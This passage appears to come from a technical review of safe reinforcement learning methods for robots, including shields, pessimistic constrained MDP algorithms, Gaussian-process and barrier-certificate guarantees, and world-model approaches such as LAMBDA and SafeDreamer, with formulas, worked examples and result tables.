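In the reported results, SPICE had 73% fewer violations than the critic version and 89% fewer than CPO. These figures come from the geometric mean of the violation ratios on each task, excluding the two tasks where every method had zero violations. When violations are summed across tasks, the reductions are 44% and 66%.

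SPICE's advantage over the critic version comes mostly from two tasks. The critic version had 398 times as many violations as SPICE on mountain car and 62 times as many on obstacle. Without these tasks, the geometric mean of the ratios falls from 3.77 to 1.09, which corresponds to only 8% fewer violations for SPICE. SPICE had more violations than the critic version on adaptive cruise control, car racing and obstacle 2. Its advantage over CPO is more robust, with 64% fewer violations when the same two tasks are left out.

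SPICE also had an information advantage, because its shield is given a description of the unsafe region in advance, while a critic has to discover that region by failing. This may account for much of the gap on the obstacle task. SPICE is attractive when a designer can write down the limits, such as a maximum speed, but the results provide little evidence about tasks where the robot must learn what counts as dangerous.

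Anderson and colleagues suggest that the three losses occurred because the linear formula can be a poor approximation and because a critic can predict dangers more than five steps ahead.

A longer horizon doesn't always reduce violations. They fell as the horizon grew on the obstacle task, but very long horizons led to more violations on adaptive cruise control, mountain car and the 2D noisy road. The error band widens with each step of the horizon, until no plan passes the safety check and the backup controller takes over.

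In most tasks, SPICE earned about as much reward as the critic version and nearly as much as CPO.

### Checking that the robot can still recover

A plan that is safe for five steps can still leave a robot in a state where it can't avoid becoming unsafe later. Model predictive shielding prevents this by requiring every plan to end in a state where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. The 2019 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* calls a state recoverable if a backup policy can bring the robot from it to such a state within N steps, without passing through an unsafe state.

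If the proposed action leads to a recoverable state, the robot takes it. Otherwise it follows the backup policy, which can still bring it to safety because the previous check showed that the current state is recoverable.

This argument assumes that the robot's motion is deterministic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) extends it to random disturbances. The method is given a formula for the robot's motion and a distribution of disturbances, instead of learning a transition model. The disturbances must be bounded.

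The backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the robot towards a resting state, such as a stopped car or an upright pole. Near that state, a standard linear controller takes over. Bastani and colleagues calculate how close the robot has to be for this controller to hold it there despite the disturbances.

To check an action, the shield simulates one step of the learned policy followed by up to N steps of the backup policy, with random disturbances. It repeats this K times and allows the action only if the robot recovers every time. If the true probability of recovery is below 1 − ε, the chance of K successes in a row is less than (1 − ε)^K. To keep this chance of a wrong approval at or below δ, the shield needs

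K ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The number of simulations doesn't depend on how many variables describe the robot. Bastani and colleagues compared the running time on the cart-pole balancing task with their estimate for an earlier method from *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019):

| ε and δ | Simulations per action | Time per action | Time per action, earlier method |
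|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958.37 s |

The earlier method uses samples to estimate the whole region the robot might reach. The number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε², compared with roughly 1/ε for the newer method.

These figures apply to one action at a time. To guarantee safety for a whole run of any length, Bastani and colleagues divide ε and δ among the steps, giving step t a share of 6/(π²(t + 1)²), with t starting at 0. The shares add up to 1 but shrink quickly. With ε and δ each totaling 0.05, the first action needs 114 simulations and the 200th needs about 18.5 million, which would take about 34 hours at the speed in the table.

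The experiments therefore used 59 simulations at every step, which gives a guarantee only for each individual step. The paper states ε = δ = 0.95, but 59 simulations correspond to ε = δ = 0.05.

The shielded policies did much better than this guarantee suggests. In cart-pole and in a task where a bicycle steers around two obstacles, they were safe in all 100 test runs. They stayed safe when Bastani and colleagues added noise and made the runs longer or the obstacles larger. Without a shield, the learned policies did very badly under these changes. Still, 100 runs without an accident can rule out only accident rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. The added noise was also Gaussian, and therefore unbounded, so those tests don't meet the theorem's assumption of bounded disturbances.

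The shield achieved some of this safety by stopping the bicycle. In about half the runs of the original bicycle task, it switched to the controller that holds the bicycle still, and the bicycle made no further progress. With larger obstacles, the bicycle hardly moved. The recovery policy lets the robot move further from its resting states, and when Bastani and colleagues removed it, the shielded policy made no progress.

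The method is reliable only if the formula is accurate. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the robot can crash even after all 59 simulations succeed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the formula with a learned Gaussian process, a model that returns a range of likely outcomes as well as a prediction. An action passes if the backup policy can recover across this range, which is calculated at 99.99% confidence. When the shield runs at every step, this check takes up most of the training time.

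### Probabilistic shields

When an environment has finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a computer can calculate the lowest achievable risk after each action. A probabilistic shield blocks actions for which this risk is too high. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields don't keep the total risk below a stated limit, even when the probabilities are exactly right. The shield checks each action separately, and risks that are each acceptable can add up to more than the limit. The state-by-state check of Satija and colleagues fails in the same way.

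Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee that the risk stays within the limit and still allow every safe policy. In an example adapted from theirs, a robot ends up in the east or the west with equal probability. In either place it can take a shortcut that always ends in an accident, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the two places is within the limit. A shield that allows both shortcuts also allows a policy that always has an accident, but a shield that blocks either shortcut interferes with a safe policy that takes only that one. When the robot is in the east, the shield has to decide whether to allow the shortcut without information about what the robot would have done in the west.

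In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by giving the agent a risk budget and making it declare, with each action, how much budget it will have in each possible next state. The average of these amounts must not exceed the current budget. In the example, the agent could assign 100% to the east and 0% to the west before it knows where it will go. The shield then allows the shortcut only in the east. Any safe policy can pass the shield if the agent declares suitable budgets.

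Their shield also works with estimated probabilities. For each transition, they calculate a confidence interval from samples, then require the budget rule to hold for the worst probabilities within the intervals. If all the intervals contain the true values, every policy that the shield allows is safe in the real environment. In the experiments, this holds with 95% confidence.

Such intervals need a lot of data. If the 5% chance of error is divided among 1,000 transitions, an outcome that never occurred in 10 samples could still have a probability as high as 65%. If it never occurred in 20,000 samples, the upper limit is 0.05%.

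Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields in three kinds of simulated task, including Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. With too few samples, they sometimes couldn't construct a shield. The shields they constructed met the safety limit. As the data grew, rewards rose towards those of a shield that used the true probabilities. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as exact often failed to meet the limit with small and moderate samples.

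The samples came from a simulator that can try every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A robot gathering data in the real world can't do this safely. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the probabilities while the agent learns. They assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. By default, they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then keep its risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%, assuming the worst probabilities within the estimated intervals. If no action meets this limit, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

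A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious, just as too large a penalty can in CAP. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action 5% of the time. Because these actions are unchecked, the method can't guarantee safety during training.

The adaptive shield was tested in five small environments, with 100 runs per setting. In one of them, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The final policy there was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in 4.0% with the adaptive shield. A shield that used the true probabilities had a similar rate, 4.5%, but let the agent collect more than twice as much reward as the adaptive shield did.

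Caution about the estimates didn't always make the agent safer. In an aircraft task, the cautious shield kept the agent on a familiar but imperfect route, because less explored routes had wider intervals and so looked more dangerous.

The experiments also show that a shield can fail to prevent unsafe episodes when its lookahead is too short. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other offers more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent learned to take the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it had no unsafe episodes. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

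Two recent methods use a critic to estimate long-term risk without a complete transition model. *ProSh* (2025) gives the agent a risk budget and checks it against a learned estimate of how safe a backup policy would be. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, which is likely to be worst early in training, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) checks whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. Its critic uses one-step safety estimates to learn how likely the agent is to complete a manoeuvre safely. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks single steps, and the agent performed equally well.

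## Guarantees that start from a policy known to be safe

Brorholt and colleagues' agent ignores its shield 5% of the time because it would otherwise learn too little. Other methods explore without such exceptions, starting from a policy known to be safe. They keep a set of transition models that fit the data so far, and run a new policy only if it would stay within the cost limit under every model in the set. As data accumulate, the set shrinks and more policies meet this condition. If the set always contains the true environment, every policy the agent runs during training is safe.

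CAP's finite-state theorem uses the same idea, but its penalty was so large that no policy passed. An agent that starts with a safe policy can run it until another policy passes.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Tao Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, present OptPess-LP, an algorithm for environments with finitely many states. It needs a starting policy whose expected total cost C₀ is strictly below the limit C. The difference, m = C − C₀, is the starting policy's safety margin. Training lasts K episodes of H steps each. Rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1. The agent observes them with noise and has to estimate them, along with the transition probabilities.

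Every estimate comes with a confidence radius

β = √(Z/n), where Z = ln(16|S|²|A|HK/δ).

Here n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state at that step of an episode (or 1 if it never has). With probability at least 1 − δ, every true value stays within β of its estimate throughout training. The proof uses the card-deck argument, which CAP's proof lacks.

Checking a policy against every model in the set would take too long, so the algorithm raises the cost by enough to cover the worst of them:

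pessimistic cost = estimated cost + (1 + H|S|)β.

One β covers the error in the cost itself. The rest covers the transitions, since each of the |S| next-state probabilities may be off by β, and a wrong next state can add at most H to the remaining cost. With rewards, the algorithm errs in the other direction:

optimistic reward = estimated reward + αβ, where α = 1 + H|S| + 4H(1 + H|S|)/m.

The estimated cost and reward of a rarely tried action are therefore both probably too high. The high reward estimate makes the agent more likely to try the action, and the high cost estimate limits how often it may do so.

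Before each episode, the algorithm calculates the pessimistic total cost of the starting policy. As long as this is at least (C + C₀)/2, halfway between the policy's true cost and the limit, the agent runs the starting policy. Once it falls below that threshold, the algorithm solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

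### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a corridor and a shortcut once per trip, so H = |S| = 1 and |A| = 2. Its starting policy is to take the corridor, where it bumps into something on 10% of trips. The limit is 30%. The shortcut earns more reward but leads to a bump on 40% of trips, and the robot isn't given this rate in advance. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on two thirds of trips.

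With K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, Z is about 18. The pessimistic bump rate of the corridor is 0.1 + 2β, and it has to fall below 0.2 before the robot may try anything else. This takes 7,190 trips. The robot then takes the shortcut as often as the pessimistic rates allow. If the measured bump rates match the true ones, training goes as follows:

| Corridor trips so far | Shortcut trips so far | Pessimistic rate, corridor | Pessimistic rate, shortcut | Permitted share of shortcuts |
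|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,190 | 0 | 0.20 | 8.48 | 1.2% |
| 15,000 | 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 31% |
| 59,000 | 41,000 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 54% |

In the first row, the permitted share q solves 0.2(1 − q) + 8.48q = 0.3. The shortcut's rate of 8.48 is impossible, since a rate can't exceed 100% of trips, but the formula doesn't cap it. At the end of training, the robot still uses the shortcut less than the limit of 30% allows, and its true bump rate is 26%.

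### Why the starting policy's margin matters

If the limit were 20% instead of 30%, the margin would be half as large and the robot would have to make about 28,800 corridor trips before its first shortcut. The confidence radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trips, so halving the margin quadruples the number of trips needed. In general, Tao Liu and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent runs the starting policy for at most H⁴|S|³|A|/m² episodes when m is below 1.

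The margin also affects regret, the total reward by which the agent falls short of the best safe policy over all K episodes. Suppose the best safe policy's pessimistic cost is above the limit by u, so the agent may not run it on its own. The agent can still choose at random between this policy and the starting policy before each episode. The starting policy is at least m/2 below the limit, so using it in a share 2u/m of episodes is enough to bring the average within the limit. Each episode that uses the starting policy loses at most H in reward, so the average loss is at most 2Hu/m per episode.

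That explains the last term of α. The largest possible u is 2(1 + H|S|)β per step, and multiplying it by 2H/m gives exactly the extra reward bonus. With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy run during training has an expected cost above the limit, and for large K the regret is at most about

(H³/m) · √(|S|³|A|K).

Because the regret grows with √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier algorithms that were optimistic about both reward and cost had regret of the same order in K, but their constraint violations also grew with √K.

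The wait can be extremely long in problems larger than the delivery example. In one such problem, an 8 by 8 grid has four actions and 50-step episodes, and the starting policy has an expected cost of 5 against a limit of 10. The pessimistic cost adds 3,201β to every step, and the total addition must fall below 2.5. For that to happen, the agent would have to run the starting policy for at least 190 billion episodes.

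### DOPE: optimism about the model as well

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (*DOPE*, 2021) implemented OptPess-LP and found that it performed very badly because it ran the starting policy for far too long. Their algorithm, also called DOPE, has narrower confidence intervals for transitions that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. In the grid above, if moves slip as in CAP's experiment, the wait falls by a factor of about 4,000, to roughly 46 million episodes, which is still far too long for a robot.

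DOPE's linear program also chooses the transition model, and can use whichever model in the confidence set gives the new policy the highest reward. A policy that satisfies the constraint on pessimistic cost in this favourable model is also safe in the real environment, because the pessimistic cost includes a penalty at least as large as the possible gap between the chosen model and the true one. The regret bound improves by a factor of √|S|, which is 8 in the grid.

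Bura and colleagues tested DOPE in small simulated environments. In one, a wireless base station sends video to a device and tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but may use its fast service for only half the time steps on average. Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP broke this limit in 20 runs. DOPE's regret eventually grew at the expected √K rate, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly. OptCMDP, which is optimistic but not pessimistic, learned fastest but broke the limit by a wide margin.

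In experiments with different starting policies, those closer to the limit led to slightly lower regret, even though the regret bound grows as the margin shrinks. A likely reason is that a less cautious starting policy earns more reward while the agent waits.

### When nobody has a safe policy

Sometimes a designer knows that a safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know the policy itself. For this case, Tao Liu and colleagues propose a Lagrangian method that tightens the cost limit in early episodes and gradually relaxes it. This keeps the total violation below a fixed bound, however long training lasts. The bound is of order H⁵|S|³|A|/m², so it may be large, and the violations occur early in training.

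The definition of total violation is also lenient, because episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. An agent that alternates between a policy that exceeds the limit by 2 and one that stays 2 below it has a total violation of zero. Bura and colleagues' measure adds up only the excesses, so it would add 2 for every second episode.

### Continuous states and Gaussian processes

Visit counts don't work in continuous state spaces, so the robot has to infer what will happen in one state from what happened in similar ones. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) did this with a statistical model of the dynamics, and used Lyapunov functions to certify that the system would remain stable. According to later work, the method is hard to use in practice because it divides the state space into cells, which is feasible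 only with a few variables, and because it needs to reset the system at every time step.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, remove the need for such resets. Their analysis uses Gaussian processes, with μ(s, a) for the predicted next state and σ(s, a) for the uncertainty, which grows with distance from the data. The safety proof needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the true next state, apart from random noise, satisfies

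|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ βσ(s, a)

for every state and action and in every round of learning. This β is a scaling factor that rises slowly over time. The dynamics functions f that satisfy all these inequalities form the set of plausible models.

The paper derives calibration from assumptions about the environment:

- The dynamics and the cost change smoothly, with no sudden jumps.
- The noise is Gaussian.
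- The dynamics are not too complicated. Formally, they have a norm of at most B in a space of functions defined by the Gaussian process's kernel, which specifies how similar the outcomes of nearby states should be.

The agent also needs at least one safe starting policy. ActSafe then learns in two stages. In the first, it ignores the reward and runs the safe policy whose path it is most uncertain about. It learns the most about the dynamics this way, so more policies become provably safe. In the second, it maximises reward among the policies it has found to be safe. The first stage matters because finding the best policy may require exploring regions that look unrewarding, which an agent that only maximised reward would never visit.

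The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode meets the limit on expected cost, and that after enough episodes the final policy is nearly the best one within reach. Each policy has to be close to one already known to be safe, so the agent can't jump across an unsafe gap. For example, a robot bicycle that is safe when parked and when riding fast, but falls over at walking pace, might never discover that riding fast is safe. The required number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

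Using Gaussian process models, ActSafe explored a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart-pole for ten episodes without violating the safety constraints. A version that used only the model's average prediction earned somewhat more reward but was unsafe.

### What changes with neural networks

Gaussian processes become impractical with large data sets and camera images, so in those cases ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks and treats their disagreement as σ. No theorem guarantees that this ensemble is calibrated. A network with random initial weights also can't keep an agent safe, so ActSafe begins with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations don't count. This period is intended for a supervised setting where early mistakes do little harm. Afterward, ActSafe had much lower costs on Safety Gym tasks than CPO and two other methods that learn from images, though one of these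 earned slightly more reward.

In 2026, Wendl and colleagues replaced the two stages with a single algorithm, SOOPER. It adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward, so the agent explores while learning its task. In simulated training, an episode ends whenever SOOPER would switch to its conservative fallback policy, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can do better safely. Wendl and colleagues prove that, for suitable kernels, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. This limits how badly the agent performs during learning, while ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy.

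To judge whether the fallback can still meet the limit, SOOPER adds λσ(s, a) to the predicted cost of each step. The theorem sets

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d) · β/σ_noise,

where C̄ is a constant at least as large as the highest cost per step, d is the number of state variables and σ_noise is the standard deviation of the environment's noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, four variables, β = 2 and noise of 0.1, λ is 5,940. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would add 594 to the predicted total, although no policy can cost more than 100. The penalty grows as the noise shrinks, because noise blurs the difference between a slightly wrong model and the truth.

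The switching rule has a more basic problem when outcomes are random. SOOPER adds the cost so far to the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback. Suppose the limit on expected total cost is 1, and squeezing past an obstacle costs 2.7 one time in three and nothing otherwise. The fallback never squeezes past, so it adds no further cost. The rule allows a first attempt because its expected cost is 0.9. If that attempt costs nothing, the rule allows a second. Ignoring discounting, the policy's expected cost is then 0.9 + ⅔ × 0.9 = 1.5. The policy therefore exceeds the limit while passing every check, even with a perfect model, which contradicts the safety theorem as stated. The risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this error.

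SOOPER did better in experiments than this suggests. It stayed within the cost limit on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the fallback policy. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres to reach a goal, choosing actions 60 times a second. Over five runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the car ended with about twice the reward of its fallback policy.

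### Learned barrier certificates

These guarantees concern expected cost. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aim for no unsafe state at all, in training or afterwards. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that the designer can describe the unsafe states, and that a safe but unrewarding policy is available. Their algorithm, CRABS, learns a barrier certificate, a function h that draws a boundary around the states the robot may visit. It has three requirements:

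1. h is at least 0 in the starting state.
2. h is negative in every unsafe state.
3. If h is at least 0 in a state, it is also at least 0 in every next state that the model considers possible under the policy.

A robot that starts inside the boundary can then never leave it, and no unsafe state lies inside. The certified region also excludes states that are safe now but from which an accident is unavoidable, because a robot in such a state would eventually have to leave the region.

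CRABS builds the first two requirements into the formula for h:

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + exp(g(s) − g(s₀))) − B(s).

Here g is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and B is a hand-designed function that is close to 0 in ordinary safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. Whatever the network has learned, h is about 1 − ln 2 = 0.31 in the starting state and always negative in unsafe states. To meet the third requirement, the training algorithm searches for states inside the boundary from which the robot might cross it, then adjusts h to remove them.

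To explore, the robot generates random variations of its certified policy and uses one only if the predicted next states lie inside the boundary. If none qualifies, it follows the certified policy. The new data make the model more precise, which lets CRABS certify a larger region.

Luo and Ma tested this on four tasks with a pendulum or a cart-pole, running each method four times and counting the episodes that reached an unsafe state. In three of the tasks, the best policy has to operate close to the safety boundary. CRABS had no unsafe episodes. The four other methods, which included CPO, often had hundreds, and they had at least 80 even on the simplest pendulum task. The standard algorithm SAC, which has no safety constraint, earned the most reward on both cart-pole tasks.

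Like SPICE, CRABS has the advantage of a description of the unsafe states, but it also needed the learned certificate. When Luo and Ma replaced the certificate with a handmade boundary, the robot committed many safety violations and earned little reward, probably because it could enter states from which it could no longer stay inside the boundary.

The four tasks have only two to four state variables, and the absence of violations was observed in experiments but has not been proven. The search can miss a state where the third requirement fails. The model's set of possible next states also contains only the average prediction of each network in an ensemble. Luo and Ma call this a coarse approximation and describe provable calibration in unfamiliar states as an open problem.

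### Can a method do without assumptions about the dynamics?

Xinhang Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, object that most guarantees for unknown dynamics still rely on restrictive assumptions: that the dynamics are deterministic, fit a particular type of model such as a Gaussian process, or change smoothly.

ReCORS uses conformal prediction. It runs a trained policy many times and records how far the real states are from the predicted ones. With 900 recorded runs and a target of 90%, it takes the 811th smallest error as the width of a safety band around future predictions. A new run then stays inside the band with probability at least 90%, however rough or random the dynamics are, as long as it comes from the same conditions as the recorded runs. ReCORS then predicts runs from 2,000 new starting states and counts those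 whose band never touches an unsafe state.

In the cart-pole task, ReCORS could verify its policy over at least 50 steps with high probability, while five other algorithms had no useful guarantee beyond 20. The guarantee is still modest. Even if all 2,000 bands are clear, the formula gives a safety probability of only

(1 − 0.03) × 0.90 × 0.95 = 83%,

where 0.03 allows for having tested a limited number of starting states. A safe policy can also be useless. Two other algorithms had long guarantees on drone tasks because their drones learned to hover almost in place.

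ReCORS avoids assumptions about the dynamics by giving up safety during training. It begins with random actions, and its error band is valid only for the policy that produced the recorded runs, so verifying a new policy requires running it on the robot first. A method that evaluates a policy before running it needs the smoothness assumptions to generalize from the data it already has.

### How much of the safety comes from the assumptions?

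Arguably, these methods assume most of the safety they prove. The delivery robot, for example, could safely take the shortcut on 22% of trips from the beginning, before collecting any data. Even if every shortcut led to a bump, its overall bump rate would be 0.78 × 10% + 22% = 29.8%, which is within the starting policy's safety margin. OptPess-LP permits less exploration than this until the robot has made thousands of trips.

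A safe starting policy isn't enough to keep later policies safe. Luo and Ma also gave SAC and CPO a safe initial policy, and both still had many unsafe episodes. Wendl and colleagues started every method from the same conservative policy, and only SOOPER met the limit on every task.

Calibration is harder to defend as an assumption than the safety of the starting policy. A designer can test a starting policy under supervision and count the accidents, but testing calibration would require data from places the robot has not yet visited, because the guarantee depends on calibration there. If a narrow strip of ice separates two dry patches of floor, a model that assumes smooth dynamics may confidently predict good grip on the ice. The theorem rules this out by assuming that B is large enough to allow for the ice, but the robot can't learn the right B from the dry floor. Singh's measurements on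 a four-legged robot suggest that the calibration assumption often fails for ensembles.

The standard reply is that some prior knowledge is unavoidable. Bura and colleagues say that a known safe policy is necessary if the constraint must always hold, and As, Sukhija and colleagues say that safety without prior knowledge is unrealistic. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two identical doors, one of which opens onto a stairwell. Any rule chooses one of the doors with a probability of at least 50%, and the stairwell could be behind that door, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk below 50%. The robot could stand still instead, but guaranteeing safety would then require prior knowledge that standing still is safe.

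This argument shows that an agent needs some knowledge, but it doesn't have to be a complete policy. CARL gets this knowledge from pretraining in other environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) presents algorithms that use past successes, past failures or a human who steps in when the robot is unsure. Its strongest guarantees apply to the algorithms based on past successes and assume known dynamics.

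Violation counts can also leave out accidents that happened while a method's prior knowledge was being gathered. ActSafe's safety record excludes its 200,000 warm-up steps. Two of the methods that Luo and Ma compared with CRABS received 40,000 steps of earlier data, some of it from unsafe runs, and the violations in those runs were not counted. Uncounted violations harm nobody if the warm-up takes place in a simulator, but on a real robot they do the same damage as counted ones.

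## Constraints inside learned world models

Most of the methods so far describe the robot's situation with a short list of numbers, such as positions and speeds. A camera produces far more data. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and most of them have nothing to do with danger. To plan from images, an algorithm can learn a world model, which has three parts:

- An encoder compresses the latest image and a memory of earlier ones into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers.
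- A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
- Further networks estimate the reward and cost that go with each latent state.

Starting from a real image, the algorithm predicts a sequence of latent states without further images. It adds up the predicted costs along this sequence and uses the total to train a policy or choose a plan. The robot can then learn from predicted accidents instead of real ones, as long as the latent states encode the hazards.

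### LAMBDA: the worst of five sampled models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to six Safety Gym tasks, using images from the robot's point of view. Its algorithm, LAMBDA, trains one world model and uses the variation in the network's weights during training to build a probability distribution over them. This takes less computation and memory than training an ensemble.

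LAMBDA draws five sets of weights from the distribution, which gives five slightly different models. It simulates 15 steps under the current policy in each model and uses value functions to estimate the reward and cost after that. It then takes the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate from the five models, so it is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, like OptPess-LP.

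Liu and colleagues' planner is more cautious than LAMBDA because it takes the worst prediction across the models at every step. If two models each predict one unsafe step, but at different times, the planner counts two unsafe steps, while LAMBDA counts one.

LAMBDA enforces the limit with an augmented Lagrangian method. Write Δ for the predicted cost minus the limit. While λ + μΔ is at least 0, the algorithm subtracts

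λΔ + (μ/2)Δ²

from the predicted reward, then replaces λ with λ + μΔ. Otherwise it sets λ to 0. The squared term makes the penalty grow faster than the excess, and μ never decreases during training. With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and an excess of 20, the penalty is 4 and λ rises to 0.3. Because the world model is a neural network, the algorithm can calculate directly how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted reward and cost.

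For every real episode of 1,000 steps, LAMBDA trains on about 12 million imagined steps. The table shows the results under a cost limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode:

| Task | Training steps | Final return | Final cost | Unsafe steps per 1,000 during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| Point Goal 2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| Car Goal 1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
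| Point Push 1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| Point Button 1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| Doggo Goal 1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA was the only method to end within the limit on all six tasks. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian each failed to do so on at least two, although they trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on the Doggo task. During training, however, LAMBDA's average cost was over the limit on every task except Point Push 1. On Point Goal 1, the robot spent about 34,000 steps in violation.

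Yarden As and colleagues also report returns, scaled so that an unconstrained PPO agent scores 1. LAMBDA averaged 1.53 and CPO 0.70, but LAMBDA's lead comes entirely from the four-legged Doggo robot, where it scored 5.4 and the other three methods scored below zero. On the other five tasks, CPO averaged 0.98 and LAMBDA 0.75, but CPO broke the cost limit on all five.

Two further experiments replaced parts of the algorithm. LAMBDA was generally less safe and earned less reward when it averaged over the five models instead of taking the highest estimates. This change removed both the optimism and the pessimism, so it doesn't show how much the pessimism about cost contributed. The robot also did considerably worse when Liu and colleagues' planner replaced the trained policy but used the same world model. The planner had no value functions and often failed to find a goal outside the camera's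 view, while LAMBDA's policy turned the robot until the goal appeared.

### SafeDreamer: planning with a single model

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) starts from a stronger world model, DreamerV3, and adds a network that predicts cost. Part of the world model's latent state consists of 48 variables with 48 possible values each, and another part serves as memory. SafeDreamer has only one world model, so its cost estimate does not reflect a lack of data.

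SafeDreamer comes in three versions. The first version plans at every step with the constrained cross-entropy method. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions, refines them over six rounds and scales up each plan's predicted cost to the length of a whole episode. If the cost limit is 2 per episode and episodes last 1,000 steps, the predicted costs of the 15 steps must add up to less than 0.03. Huang and colleagues avoid a limit of 0 because the model often predicts a tiny positive cost even in a safe state, so every plan might exceed the limit.

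The second version plans in the same way but also subtracts a weighted estimate of long-term cost when it ranks the plans that pass. The third trains a policy on imagined paths with the same augmented Lagrangian method as LAMBDA. It makes decisions much faster because it doesn't plan while the robot is moving.

Huang and colleagues tested these versions on five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with five runs each. After 2 million steps, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% less cost. They had lowered LAMBDA's limit to 2 as well, so the difference doesn't come from a stricter limit. But their robots had a rear camera view as well as a forward one, so these costs are hard to compare with those reported by As and colleagues.

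SafeDreamer also did well on driving tasks. On Car-Racing, where CAP's car skidded in nearly half of its training episodes, SafeDreamer finished with an average of 0.04 skidding steps and a return of 763. DreamerV3 without a constraint had 580 skidding steps and a return of 775. On a harder racetrack with barriers, the constraint lowered the cost from 56.4 to 0.43 and the return from 32.2 to 25.3. In a traffic simulator, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten tests, but the tests used the same road as its training.

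No version was best on every task. Planning at every step earned more reward when obstacles moved, but the trained policy was better at pushing a box, which takes a precise manoeuvre that the planner rarely found.

### Where the scores stand

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, built on SafeDreamer to reduce accidents early in training. Their algorithm first trains on recorded data, then continues in the real environment. There it chooses at random between an action from the old policy and one from a new policy, favouring the action with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. Each entry below gives the return, with the cost in brackets, on image-based tasks:

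| Task | FOSP | SafeDreamer with planning | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 21.5 (0.2) | 20.1 (0.6) | 22.3 (45) |
| Point Goal 2 | 13.5 (0.23) | 13.0 (1.7) | 13.8 (51) |
| Point Button 1 | 18.1 (2.1) | 12.4 (5.5) | 17.1 (76) |
| Point Push 1 | 13.2 (0.1) | 8.1 (0.7) | 3.7 (35) |
| Car Goal 2 | 14.5 (0.07) | 11.2 (0.34) | 15.5 (52) |

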